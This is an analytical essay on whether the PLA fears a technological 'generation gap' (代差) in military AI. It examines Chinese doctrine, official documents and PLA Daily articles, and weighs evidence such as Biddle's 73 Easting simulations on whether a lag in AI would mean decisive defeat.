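# The fear of a "generation gap" (代差) in Chinese military writing on artificial intelligence

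## What a generation gap in military technology is

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Chinese Communist Party through a Central Military Commission chaired by Xi Jinping. *Towards A 'World Class' Military*, by Zhang Jian, recounts how the PLA began as a peasant army and started modernizing in 1978 under Deng Xiaoping, a drive that Xi has since accelerated. The PLA now aims to be a "world-class" military by mid-century, which in practice means comparing itself with the United States. In *Chinese Military Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the American analyst Elsa Kania testified to a US congressional commission that the PLA learns from the American military, targets it and hopes to surpass it.

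A generation gap (代差, *daicha*) exists when one military's technology is so far behind another's that it belongs to an earlier generation. Kania, whose 2017 report *Battlefield Singularity* introduced English readers to the Chinese fear of such a gap, translates the term as "generational gap". Today the fear is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), but the underlying worry is older.

### The three stages of modernization

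Chinese doctrine divides modernization into mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, each with its own form of war. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida Masafumi, 2022) takes the reasoning behind these stages from a 2013 textbook by the PLA's Academy of Military Science. War uses materials, energy and information. Mechanized war uses materials and energy to destroy things, as a tank does with its armour, engine and gun. Informatized war depends on information. For example, a radar aircraft finds a target that a fighter pilot cannot see and sends its position to the fighter's long-range missile.

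In intelligentized war (智能化战争), AI makes some of the judgments. An air-defence system, for example, might identify incoming missiles and fire at them without human approval, because a human would react too slowly. Iida reports that Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science have argued for letting machines act on their own in this way in air, missile and network defence, but that people should still decide whether to start or end the fighting.

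The stages overlap. A navy can buy its first modern destroyers, network them and test drones in the same year. In July 2020 Xi called on the PLA to speed up all three stages together. *中國大陸「機械化信息化智能化融合發展」之研究* (Chuang, Chen and Hsu, 2022) examines this policy from Taiwan.

Hsieh Yu-lin's 2020 article in a Taiwanese air force journal, *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, reports that the PLA counts intelligentized war as the fifth generation of war, after wars of blades, firearms, machines and information. But PLA writers disagree about how sharply it breaks from informatized war, and Iida's survey records three views. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the National Defense University compare AI with gunpowder and steam. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call intelligentized war "the highest form of informatized warfare". Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering thinks the answer depends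 on how far AI develops. If Ren and Jing are right, an army that trails in AI is behind within the current form of war, and "generation gap" overstates the difference. The 2019 defence white paper cautiously placed intelligentized war only "on the horizon".

### One word, two uses

The simpler use of the term concerns a single kind of equipment, usually fighter aircraft. Xinmin Weekly (2022), a Shanghai magazine, gives the standard Chinese account. While American and Soviet third-generation fighters were competing around the world, Chinese manufacturers were still at the second generation and stayed there until the J-10 first flew in 1998.

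Generation numbers are a convention. According to Xinmin Weekly, NATO's third generation is roughly Russia's fourth. It puts stealth aircraft such as the American F-22 in a fourth generation, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fighter Generations* (2008) puts the F-22 in a fifth. A generation gap depends on whether the older aircraft can still compete. In mock combat in 2004, Indian pilots in Su-30s beat Americans in F-15Cs, an aircraft of the same generation. *Fighter Generations* says the same excellent pilots "wouldn't stand a chance" against the F-22. An association that supports the US Air Force publishes the American magazine, so some salesmanship is likely, but the claim illustrates the idea that skill can't make up for a generation gap.

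Greater numbers may not close a generation gap. *Study on asymmetrical systemic aerial confrontation*, a Chinese aeronautics paper, simulated air campaigns between evenly matched, unevenly matched and extremely unevenly matched fighter forces, and concluded that quantity can hardly make up for very poor quality. That suggests a rough test. The weaker side has a generation gap, rather than a shortage, if buying more of the same aircraft wouldn't restore the balance.

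The harder use concerns whole forms of war. Lu Jun, chief scientist of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, gives the clearest version in *什么是真正的信息化战争* ("What Is Real Informatized War?"). He defines a form of war by its main weapons, military organization, operational thinking and way of fighting. In his ranking of recent wars, the United States began to move in 1991 from mechanized war fought by separate platforms to mechanized war supported by information systems, and had completed the shift by 2003, in Iraq. In Libya in 2011, NATO showed what Lu calls the "cross-generation advantage" (跨代优势) of the newer form over the older one.

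This scheme counts even the 2003 Iraq war as mechanized and places real informatized war in the future. The Chinese news site Huanqiu accordingly ran the article under a headline claiming that China and the United States were both at the starting line of informatized war. The size of a gap between forms of war therefore depends a good deal on where the writer draws the boundaries. This is also true of fighter generations, although the aircraft in each generation can be counted.

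Lu's phrase differs slightly from 代差. Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, use 代差 for the overall difference between Chinese and American military capability, though they write from a defence institute in Taiwan. A separate term such as 时代差, "a gap between eras", would distinguish the meanings, but military writers do not appear to have settled on one. Readers must tell from context whether a Chinese author means that the PLA needs better aircraft or that it is preparing for the wrong kind of war.

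### Lags, surprises and inexperience

Chinese has an ordinary word for being behind, 差距 (*chaju*), and official texts use it freely. *建设一支听党指挥能打胜仗作风优良的人民军队*, an exposition of Xi's military thinking, says there is still a large *chaju* between the PLA's modernization and both what national security requires and the world's advanced level. That is a serious admission, but it describes a lag between armies developing in the same direction. An army can close such a lag by doing what it already does, only faster, while a generation gap implies that this won't work.

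Technological surprise (技术突袭) is the sudden appearance of an enemy capability that the other side is not ready to counter. Huang Kun, in *中国军事思想中"智能化战争"概念的兴起*, a self-published paper, lists it among the dangers of China's habit of letting theorists run ahead of slow-moving official strategy. Surprise depends on timing and warning, whereas a generation gap is the distance between the two sides. A gap can exist without surprise, as when a country watches a rival build stealth fighters for fifteen years and still has no match for them. Surprise can also occur between equal powers. If one unveils a jammer that nobody expected, the other may lose badly for a month and then copy it.

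Lack of combat experience is a further weakness, and some Chinese officers rank it above the others. *War in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Barno and Bensahel 2018) reports that the retiring general He Lei suggested the PLA's greatest weakness compared with the United States was that it had never fought a real war. None of its new ships and jets had been through combat. Xi has voiced a related doubt in private. In a November 2017 speech in *On Strengthening and Revitalizing the Armed Forces*, a collection for internal study by officers, he told commanders to ask themselves whether they were ready to fight at once and whether they could win, which even the newest equipment would not guarantee.

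### Two test cases

An army whose aircraft are a generation older than the enemy's but whose command software is just as good has, by definition, an equipment gap. On Lu's criteria it does not have a gap between forms of war, because it differs from the enemy in its main weapons but not in organization, thinking or way of fighting. Chinese writers have reason to take this case seriously. In a passage on stealth fighters, Xinmin Weekly insists that one advanced jet guarantees nothing and that "the system is king", meaning ground radars, drones, early-warning aircraft and fighters of different ages working together. As evidence it cites General Wilsbach, then commander of US Pacific Air Forces, who said in March 2022 that China's KJ-500 radar aircraft was helping some of the country's very long-range missiles, and that he was very interested in how to break that chain.

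Good software can send an old fighter to the right place and give its missile a target, but it can't make the fighter hard to see on radar. If the aircraft are old enough, the equipment gap will decide the air battle however good the software is.

An army could have no equipment gap with its opponent and still take ten times as long to make decisions. This is close to what writers on intelligentized war fear most. Dong Jianmin, whom Iida cites, argues that decisions which rely on commanders alone will come too late to be of use, because people cannot absorb battlefield data as fast as it changes. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, published in the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) similarly contrast traditional war, in which reports climb the chain of command until a commander weighs them up, with the use of algorithms that can correlate the same kind of data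 in seconds or milliseconds.

Whether a tenfold difference in decision speed amounts to a generation gap depends on how much time the fight allows. Suppose one headquarters decides in three seconds and another in thirty. If a missile is forty seconds away, both can get a shot off. If it is twenty seconds away, only the faster one can, though the ratio between them hasn't changed. For a decision about whether to open peace talks, a tenfold delay might not matter.

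Whether the word "generation" fits also depends on why the slow army is slow. It fits if the army lacks machines that can do the sorting, because the cause is then technological, but an army whose officers are waiting for permission needs different habits. The PLA has some of this second problem. Kania, in The Strategy Bridge's *数字化 – 网络化 – 智能化* (2017), describes a force that keeps authority at the top and whose commanders use information technology to bypass the chain of command and micromanage. Zhang Xicheng (2026), in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, also in *PLA Daily*, goes further and argues that the first gulf to cross is in thinking, ahead of hardware. He complains that some units have their new equipment but still plan by old experience and run intelligentized platforms with a mechanized-war mindset. Under Lu's definition, this does count towards a gap between forms of war, because thinking and organization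 are half of it, but buying AI would not fix the problem.

### Why the idea carries weight in China

Chinese schoolchildren learn the phrase 落后挨打, roughly "fall behind and take a beating". It refers to the century after 1840, when Britain, Japan and other better-armed powers repeatedly defeated China. Xi has applied this lesson to the PLA, saying that once military backwardness sets in, its effect on national security "will be fatal". He added that scenes of past defeats in the historical record pained him deeply. Mei, Fei and Qian quote these remarks in *新时代改革强军的伟大实践* (2022), an official account by Xinhua (the state news agency) and *PLA Daily*. An earlier Xinhua account in Wenhui Bao (2015) also quotes them. Xuexi Xiaozu's *习近平因何场景而痛彻肺腑* (2015), a commentary on Xi's speeches, dates them to a closed meeting on 27 December 2013.

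In the same speech Xi blamed an unsound command system, a badly proportioned force and lagging policy. He was arguing for an organizational reform that later cut 300,000 posts, and alarm is useful to a leader who wants to break up old headquarters. In December 2016 he came closer to the idea of a gap between forms of war when he said that an army whose size, structure and composition fall behind the way wars are fought may lose the initiative, both in strategy and in war itself. Xi does not mention AI in any of these remarks. The official English summary of his November 2015 reform speech, *Strengthen the Armed Forces Through Reform*, has a milder tone. In it, Xi speaks of seeking "a competitive edge in military technologies" and does not mention backwardness.

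The 1991 Gulf War provided a modern example of a generation gap. Before it began, analysts had forecast between 12,000 and 30,000 American deaths. Fewer than 400 Americans died, and the ground war lasted 100 hours after six weeks of bombing, according to Tsukamoto Katsuya, in *軍事における革命（RMA）の萌芽としての湾岸戦争*. Iraq's army was large and heavily mechanized, with many Soviet and Chinese weapons, so Chinese officers could see how much it resembled their own. Wang and Ke (1998), in *划时代的军事革命* ("An Epoch-Making Military Revolution"), put the coalition's losses at some 40 aircraft in more than 100,000 sorties and summed the war up as silicon chips beating steel. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, rejects outright the standard account that technology explains the result. The PLA of the 1990s largely accepted that account, but its writers were also concerned with ideas and organization. Wang Wei-chi,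 in *中共對信息時代軍事變革之觀點*, says they believed that mature information technology forces changes in military thought and organization, with theory at the centre.

China came late to that revolution. The United States held what Kania calls an "uncontested advantage" in the technologies behind the Second Offset, the American effort from the 1970s to counter the Soviet Union's larger forces with precision weapons and better sensors. The PLA spent the following decades adding information technology to its equipment and then trying to connect its systems. Lu still described a "double leap", through mechanization and informatization at once, as a central problem for Chinese defence. This is why Kania's report describes the PLA as fearing "another" generation gap. In AI, however, she saw no country with an uncontested lead in 2017. Chinese strategists could therefore hope for what they call overtaking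 on the curve (弯道超车), which means passing the leader at a moment of technological change instead of following the leader's path. Chai and Hsieh call military AI a "window of opportunity" for narrowing the gap with the United States, although they expect China to remain behind in the short term. Zhang Xicheng warns that an army that starts even slightly late will struggle to find another such opportunity.

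## What Chinese military texts say about falling behind in AI

The claim that the PLA fears a generation gap in AI reached English readers from a single Chinese source. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) makes the claim in its summary and again in its main text. Both endnotes cite a workshop summary that the journal *China Military Science* published on 2 April 2016.

### The AlphaGo workshop

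The workshop was about AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) explains that AlphaGo had learned from the games of human experts and then from playing against itself, and that it found tactics human players had never discovered. PLA strategists therefore concluded that AI could do the sort of complex analysis a commander does in war.

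The result was also awkward for China. Kania treats AlphaGo as a showpiece of American AI. When it played the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, censors banned websites from streaming the match live. Chinese scientists reportedly planned to challenge AlphaGo with their own program, but apparently never managed to.

The workshop's participants came from the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. The academy advises the Central Military Commission, helps write doctrine and publishes *China Military Science*, so the participants worked close to where the PLA decides how it will fight. But the workshop summary is a collection of opinions, and its publication did not mean the PLA had adopted them.

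The finding depends on Kania's reading. She puts "generational gap" in quotation marks without giving the Chinese, although the same sentence in the summary includes the characters for "powerful adversary." She also doesn't name a speaker, so it is unclear whether anyone at the workshop said 代差 or whether the others agreed. There is no particular reason to doubt her, since the Chinese government used the term three years later. But the workshop summary is thin evidence for what a whole army fears, and her account of intelligentized warfare also draws on it.

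In a footnote, she warns that her use of "the PLA" does not imply that its leaders hold a unified view, and that technical officers probably think differently from commanders. She found no agreed body of theory on AI in warfare, only early speculation and experiment, some of it perhaps irrationally enthusiastic. She also thought that the army, navy and other services might use the new priority to compete for money, so an officer who warns of a gap may both believe in it and want a bigger budget.

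American plans had already drawn the PLA's attention to military AI before AlphaGo made the subject vivid. In January 2016, before the match, Pang Hongliang of the National Defense University wrote in *PLA Daily* that a military revolution based on AI was dawning. Kania cites him as one of the PLA researchers following the Third Offset, an American programme to keep a military lead through AI, robotics and related technologies.

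On 18 March, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College predicted a battlefield "singularity", a point at which human minds can no longer keep up with the speed of combat. Kania took her title from this idea. In Chen's prediction, humans fall behind machines rather than one military falling behind another, and this would happen to American commanders as much as to Chinese ones.

### Liu Guozhi and the official documents

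Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi gave the best-known warning in March 2017, while attending the National People's Congress, China's legislature. He directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, so his views carry far more weight than those of a command college lecturer. Liu thought AI would change how units organize, equip themselves and fight. In Kania's translation, he urged the PLA to "seize the opportunity to change paradigms" and added, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

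The Chinese phrase translated as "change paradigms" is 弯道超车, "overtaking on the curve." Liu was urging the PLA to overtake its rival and warning it about being "disrupted" if it didn't. He does not mention a generation gap in the passage Kania quotes, and "disrupted" is much vaguer than "defeated." The head of a science commission would also be expected to give this kind of warning about science.

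Four months later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. The plan has more authority than anything an individual officer writes, and its tone is confident. It calls AI "a new focal point of international competition" and aims to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. It lists defence equipment and support for command decisions among AI's uses. According to Kania, the leadership saw a "major strategic opportunity" in AI.

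*China's National Defense in the New Era*, the defence white paper of July 2019, expresses the fear at the same level of authority. It states that China's military security is "confronted by risks from technology surprise and growing technological generation gap". The Chinese text uses 技术代差, so "generation gap" is certainly a translation of 代差 here. The word "growing" implies that the government thought a gap already existed.

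The white paper discusses AI elsewhere, but that sentence is not about AI. The government had just admitted that the PLA had yet to finish mechanization and urgently needed to improve its informatization. An army short of modern vehicles and working networks would have worried about a technological gap even without AI. The sentence can fairly be cited as proof that Beijing officially feared a generation gap in military technology, but citing it as proof of a fear about AI requires assuming that it refers mainly to AI, when AI may be just one of the technologies it covers.

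White papers are also written for the public, and this one had to explain a rising defence budget to readers at home and abroad. Admitting weakness helps to do that, though the admission could still be true. Two years earlier, Kania had reported the same two worries, a generation gap and a surprise attack using new technology, which suggests that the white paper used phrases already familiar inside the PLA.

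Part of the complaint is now out of date. In the *Global Times*, Guo Yuandan (2026) quotes the military commentator Zhang Junshe as saying that the PLA has basically achieved mechanization and made important progress in informatization, while intelligentization has only just begun. Zhang was commenting on the defence budget of March 2026, when a military spokesman for the first time named intelligentization as a spending priority alongside mechanization and informatization. If Zhang is right, a Chinese official who complained of a generation gap today would be more likely to mean AI than one in 2019 was.

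### What *PLA Daily* has printed since 2020

Much of the recent writing comes from *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, and foreign readers easily overrate it. The Washington Times (2026) covered a September 2025 article in which Chai Shan argued that air warfare would "ultimately and inevitably" become intelligentized. It called the article "an internal Chinese military report", though it had been published in a newspaper. It also quoted the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, as saying the article had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy".

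The institute's phrase is reasonable if read narrowly. The Commission's own newspaper is unlikely to print an essay that contradicts policy, but the essays it prints are not necessarily policy. Many of the relevant pieces appear on a page called Military Forum, where officers and academics sign their own arguments in columns such as "Contending Views". A single article there is good evidence of what an officer is allowed to say, but several that agree over some years are better evidence of what officers commonly think.

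In May 2020 a contributor to *PLA Daily*'s Military Forum listed the dangers of AI in war and put competition first. The contributor argued that states will take risks with immature systems because no great power dares to fall behind its rivals. The contributor attributes this fear to every great power and describes it as a source of danger, rather than advising anyone to hurry.

A year later another contributor explained why a lag might hurt. On the Military Forum page of 18 May 2021 there is a list of how long armies have needed to observe the enemy, make sense of what they see, decide and act:

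- about three days in the 1991 Gulf War
- about three hours in Kosovo in 1999
- 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001
- 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003
- almost no time for the armed drones used over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

The last figure is for a drone attacking a target it has just found, probably a much smaller job than the one that took three days in 1991, so the trend is less smooth than it looks. The writer concludes that windows of advantage now close almost as soon as they open. That would hurt an army that is behind, but it would not obviously help the army in front, because its advantages would be just as brief.

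In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (12 November 2026), Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng argue that no advantage established before a war will last once AI is involved, because each side's systems keep learning from new data. They think the rate of improvement is what matters, and write that the longer a war goes on, the stronger the strong become and the weaker the weak become. Of the 2026 articles, this one comes closest to explaining how a small lag could grow into a generation gap. By the same reasoning, though, an army that starts behind but learns faster would overtake its opponent.

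They do not use 代差. They use 能力差距, "capability gap", which is built on the ordinary word for being behind, and say that all countries are investing in military AI to get ahead and to avoid a clear gap. They also deny that the move to AI is a passive response to the threat of war. They attribute it to competition, progress in the technology, and the need to process more battlefield data than people can handle. They list an arms race among the risks, so they are not simply calling for more speed.

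*平衡好"技术差"与"代价差"* ("Balancing the 'Technology Gap' and the 'Cost Gap'"), published in the same newspaper around June 2026, comes closer to treating a gap as decisive. It claims that a lead in AI-assisted decisions, precision weapons, drones and cyber warfare allows a 降维打击 ("dimension-reducing strike"), an expression from Liu Cixin's science fiction for an attack that the victim cannot resist. But it describes the gap as something to inflict on an enemy. Its title also calls for weighing the gap against its cost, which suggests that a technological lead is not decisive by itself.

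The two *PLA Daily* articles from late November 2026 used in the previous section focus more on the PLA's own habits. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng want to take the lead in thinking about future war. The commander they describe stops looking for the single best plan, because it changes while he looks, and settles for one that is likely enough to work.

Zhang Xicheng is much more urgent. He compares preparing for intelligentized war to a compulsory exam question, and then to a quiz in which the first to answer wins the point. He writes that whoever fails to come first will be forced onto the defensive, and that doing nothing hands the enemy the initiative. But even he does not say that a late army must lose, and he does not use 代差 or name the United States. He fears missing the chance to overtake, so he cannot think the race is already lost.

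### Close to catching up, or losing?

Kania's report also contains the hopeful reading. Just before she first mentions the generational gap, she writes that China no longer sees itself as technologically inferior but as "close to catching up with and overtaking" the United States in AI. Her support for this is also modest, since she cites an earlier article of her own. But in June 2016, three months after the AlphaGo match, *PLA Daily* had published an article with the question of how defence technology could overtake on the curve as its headline.

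The hope had some basis in 2017. By Kania's figures, Chinese researchers had published more papers on deep learning than Americans since 2014, and a leading AI association accepted about the same number of papers from each country for its 2017 meeting. But LinkedIn data showed about 50,000 people working in AI in China and 850,000 in the United States, and China was behind in AI chips.

Other analysts have reached different conclusions. The American analyst Michael Dahm, writing in *War on the Rocks* in 2020, concluded that the PLA thought it was losing. In 2024 Chai and Hsieh, the Taiwanese analysts who call AI a window of opportunity, attributed China's lag in military AI partly to American restrictions on technology. They expected the PLA to work around this by concentrating on a few areas of warfare or combining existing equipment in new ways. Their article is useful evidence of how Taiwan,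 the neighbour China threatens most directly, sees the PLA, but not of the PLA's own view.

These readings conflict less than they seem to. Kania describes China, including its companies and universities, as close to catching up, but the fear she describes concerns the PLA and the capabilities it can field. A country can have excellent AI laboratories and an army that makes poor use of them, and the PLA had already been slow to absorb information technology.

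The texts of 2026 express concern about integrating AI into the force more than plain confidence or plain dread. Zhang Xicheng complains that an advanced AI weapon is only a "technological ornament" if its data does not flow to the rest of the force and nobody is trained to use it. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, also identifies integration as the key to intelligentization. A PLA officer could read that Chinese AI models were nearly level with American ones and still worry about a generation gap, because his headquarters would not have those models.

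## Would a lag in military AI mean decisive defeat?

Chinese military writers warn of lost initiative and closing windows of opportunity, but they seldom explain why an army that is behind in AI would lose. Some hope China will be the side that is ahead. Wang and colleagues quote Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, who described the aim of intelligentization as creating "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries".

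An argument that a lag in military AI would mean decisive defeat needs something like the four premises below. They are a reconstruction, and none of the Chinese texts discussed so far contains all of them.

1. AI creates a new form of war, so an army built for the old form cannot compete.
2. The side with better AI decides faster and therefore wins.
3. Greater numbers, better-trained troops or other weapons cannot make up the difference.
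4. The side that falls behind cannot catch up in time.

### A new form of war

The strongest argument for a new form of war is the battlefield "singularity" that Chen Hanghui predicted in 2016, when combat becomes too fast for people to make the decisions. People are already the slowest part of some fights. A modern stealth fighter's radar and data links, for example, build a picture of the sky faster than the pilot can decide how to respond. If one side lets machines make that decision, the other must do the same or lose, and then no officer on either side is directing the fight.

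Some contributors to *PLA Daily* expect that a lag in military AI would mean decisive defeat. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, surveyed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper printed in 2023 and found that 132 mentioned intelligentization. Some writers cited AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself and beat the program that had studied human games. They inferred that AI could learn to fight without any human experience of war, and that only another AI could then defeat it. But nobody can rehearse a war the way a program rehearses Go, which has fixed rules and can be played millions of times.

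The fullest Chinese argument that AI does not create a new form of war comes from two civilian academics, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance"). They call AI an "enabler" (赋能器) of informatized war. It makes individual weapons better and cheaper, lets drone swarms keep fighting after losing some drones, and speeds up decisions. For all of this, it depends on radars, radios and missiles that armies already have. They argue that AI is a branch of information technology, so it does not rank with gunpowder or the computer. They prefer the term "informatization plus specialized intelligence".

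In 2020 they described AI as a tool for narrow tasks with clear rules, such as board games and image recognition, though they allowed for a sudden leap. That description is now out of date because today's models do far more.

Even if Jia and Wang are right, an army that lags in AI could still lose badly. They themselves believe that when one side decides much faster than the other, the slower side's whole system can collapse. Falling behind in an old form of war can be as fatal as preparing for the wrong one. Their argument does undermine the idea that existing strengths become worthless, since an army with good radars, missiles and crews can add AI to them later.

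They also argue that AI leaves nuclear deterrence stable. Drones with conventional warheads cannot destroy a hardened missile silo. They would also struggle to find every mobile launcher hidden in mountain tunnels deep inside a large country, or every missile submarine in the ocean. Better software doesn't help when the sensor has received no signal. A country defeated in an AI-enabled conventional war might lose a fleet or an island, but it could still destroy the winner's cities, which limits how decisive the defeat could be.

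This reasoning applies better to launchers and warheads than to the networks that carry the order to fire. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found Chinese defence experts who worry about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Most of the experts he cites also think AI and related technologies could make pre-emptive strikes more common. Jia and Wang expect the opposite in conventional war, because each side will be better able to destroy the other's bases, carriers and radars, making both more afraid to start a war. This is less convincing than their nuclear argument, because the same ability gives an advantage to whoever shoots first.

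### Whether the faster side wins

The claim about speed rests on the decision cycle, or OODA loop, an idea from the American air force colonel John Boyd. It has four steps, which an air-defence crew might go through like this:

- **Observe:** the radar picks up a new object.
- **Orient:** the crew compare it with what they already knew and conclude that it is a missile.
- **Decide:** they choose to fire two interceptors.
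- **Act:** they fire and watch for a hit, which begins the next cycle.

The two sides' cycles affect each other. If the attacker releases decoys before the crew have finished deciding, the crew's decision will no longer fit the situation and they will have to start again. A fast enough attacker can keep forcing them to restart until they lose.

AI speeds up some of the four steps more than others. Wang and colleagues think it suits observing and orienting, such as spotting and classifying targets, but is less dependable when a decision is ambiguous. They were judging the models of late 2025, so AI has probably become more dependable since. Their evidence on the PLA is more durable. They reviewed over 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025, along with officers' statements and news reports. They found only conceptual discussion of using AI to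 speed up the decision cycle and no sign of a working system, though secrecy might explain some of that.

Chinese experts write frankly about the obstacles to military AI, including a shortage of combat data. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Several authors pointed out that China has not fought a war in over four decades and that its exercises lack the intensity of combat. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data exists only on paper. Bresnick probably overcounts the problems a little, because he treats a recommendation to develop something as evidence that the PLA lacks it. But Wang and colleagues found later articles that described the same shortage and proposed filling it with simulated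 data. Simulations, however, tend to repeat what their designers already believe about the enemy.

Deception makes the shortage worse, and deciding faster on false information only leads an army to make mistakes sooner. Contributors to *PLA Daily* in 2023 acknowledged that reconnaissance produces large amounts of unlabelled data, in which enemy camouflage mixes false information with true. Others have since warned about fake signals, maps and videos made to fool the PLA's AI.

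The experts in Bresnick's study also doubted that AI weapons were reliable enough. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and jamming can cut the links that coordinate a drone swarm. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead, but Bresnick notes that the American military seems to have similar trouble with trust and data. A lead in developing AI may therefore give a military a much smaller advantage in combat.

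If a commander must approve each decision, the decision cycle can go no faster than the commander. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for set phrases. Articles that gave a human commander the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, slightly faster than the newspaper's coverage of AI as a whole. These counts can't show what officers believe, as Lim says, but they do show what the institution keeps authorizing.

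The PLA has reason to worry about its commanders. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, grasp their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, whom Lim describes as the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. Lim sees the purges and the enthusiasm for AI as products of the same distrust of commanders. AI might help a weak commander, but he might equally end up approving whatever it suggests.

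Speed is most likely to win where the task is narrow, the sensors are good and there is no time to consult anyone, as in missile defence and electronic warfare. Jia and Wang describe American work on jammers that learn to counter an unfamiliar radar during the fight, whereas older jammers have fixed responses to known radars.

### Numbers, skill and other weapons

Lanchester's square law, which Jia and Wang cite in their discussion of drone swarms, gives an idea of how far numbers can make up for quality. Under this law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If AI made each American drone twice as effective as a Chinese one, China would need about 41 per cent more drones (√2 times as many) to be even. If each American drone were four times as effective, China would need twice as many.

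The law assumes that every unit can find and shoot at the enemy. That assumption fails against stealth fighters, which helps explain why larger numbers could do little to help the weaker side in the Chinese air-combat simulations described earlier. It fits better for cheap drones, which China leads the world in making. The side with better AI could also run out of weapons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026), Rush Doshi and colleagues write that the American arsenal is too depleted to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

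The best evidence on the harder question of whether skill can make up for technology comes from the Gulf War. Biddle pointed out that American marines lost fewer of their 1960s tanks than the US Army lost of its newest model, though the PLA mostly took the war as proof of what technology can do. At the US Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, a practised resident unit simulating Soviet-made T-72s almost always beat visiting units in the newest American tanks.

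Biddle's main test was the battle of 73 Easting, on 26 February 1991. Three American cavalry troops attacked an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm and destroyed it, losing one vehicle to Iraqi fire. The Americans had thermal sights that could see through the sand, and their aircraft controlled the sky. But the Iraqis had made serious mistakes. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles marked the tanks' positions and could not stop a shell. Their lookouts gave no warning, so many crews were probably out of their tanks when the attack began.

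The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organization, had rebuilt the battle as a computer simulation, so researchers could change one thing at a time and rerun it.

| Version of the battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As fought, with both Iraqi mistakes | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get a warning | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
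| Iraqis get a warning but stay behind sand piles | about 2 |
| Both mistakes, Americans without thermal sights | 16 |
| Warning but sand piles, Americans without thermal sights | 39 |
| Both mistakes, Americans without thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Both mistakes, but the American force arrives strung out | more than 25 |

When the Iraqis corrected both mistakes, the Americans lost over 70 per cent of their vehicles, even with all their technology. Correcting only one mistake gained the Iraqis almost nothing. Biddle concludes that technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, because an army's errors do it more harm when its enemy has better weapons. Skill can therefore make up for worse technology, but only if it is close to perfect.

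The standard is even higher than the table suggests. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, explains that the simulated Iraqis performed as well as Americans in every other respect. Critics such as Daryl Press had argued that either American technology or American skill would have been enough for a one-sided victory. Biddle replied that he was explaining the coalition's extraordinarily low losses, not its victory, which had surprised nobody. So his evidence is stronger on whether a skilled army can inflict heavy losses on a winning enemy than on whether it can prevent that enemy from winning.

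In *Peace Disease*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) list PLA weaknesses in joint operations, submarine warfare and hitting unplanned targets. They also think that splitting command between an officer and a political commissar could slow decisions, and they warn of falsified training certificates. Ma (2026), in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, reports that they cite Chinese studies that call heavily scripted pilot training "nanny-style". Jones and colleagues set out to find weaknesses and relied partly on interviews with people from the United States, Taiwan and other places wary of China. They also say that China has improved almost across the board, and that any military would struggle against another great power.

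If Biddle is right, a PLA with AI as good as America's could still lose to a more skilled opponent, and a PLA with worse AI would suffer more from each mistake. But AI also blurs his distinction between skill and technology. Jia and Wang note that a fighter pilot takes about five years and $3 million to $11 million to train, while an army can copy a trained AI pilot at once. In 1996 Biddle could treat skill as something only people had. As more of it moves into software, an army that is behind in AI will find it harder to make up the difference with skill.

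### Catching up in time

The best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are now only months behind the best American models. The PLA can put them on its own computers without needing a foreign company's permission. Military equipment takes much longer to field. The F-22, for example, took about 15 years from its prototype's first flight to being ready for operations.

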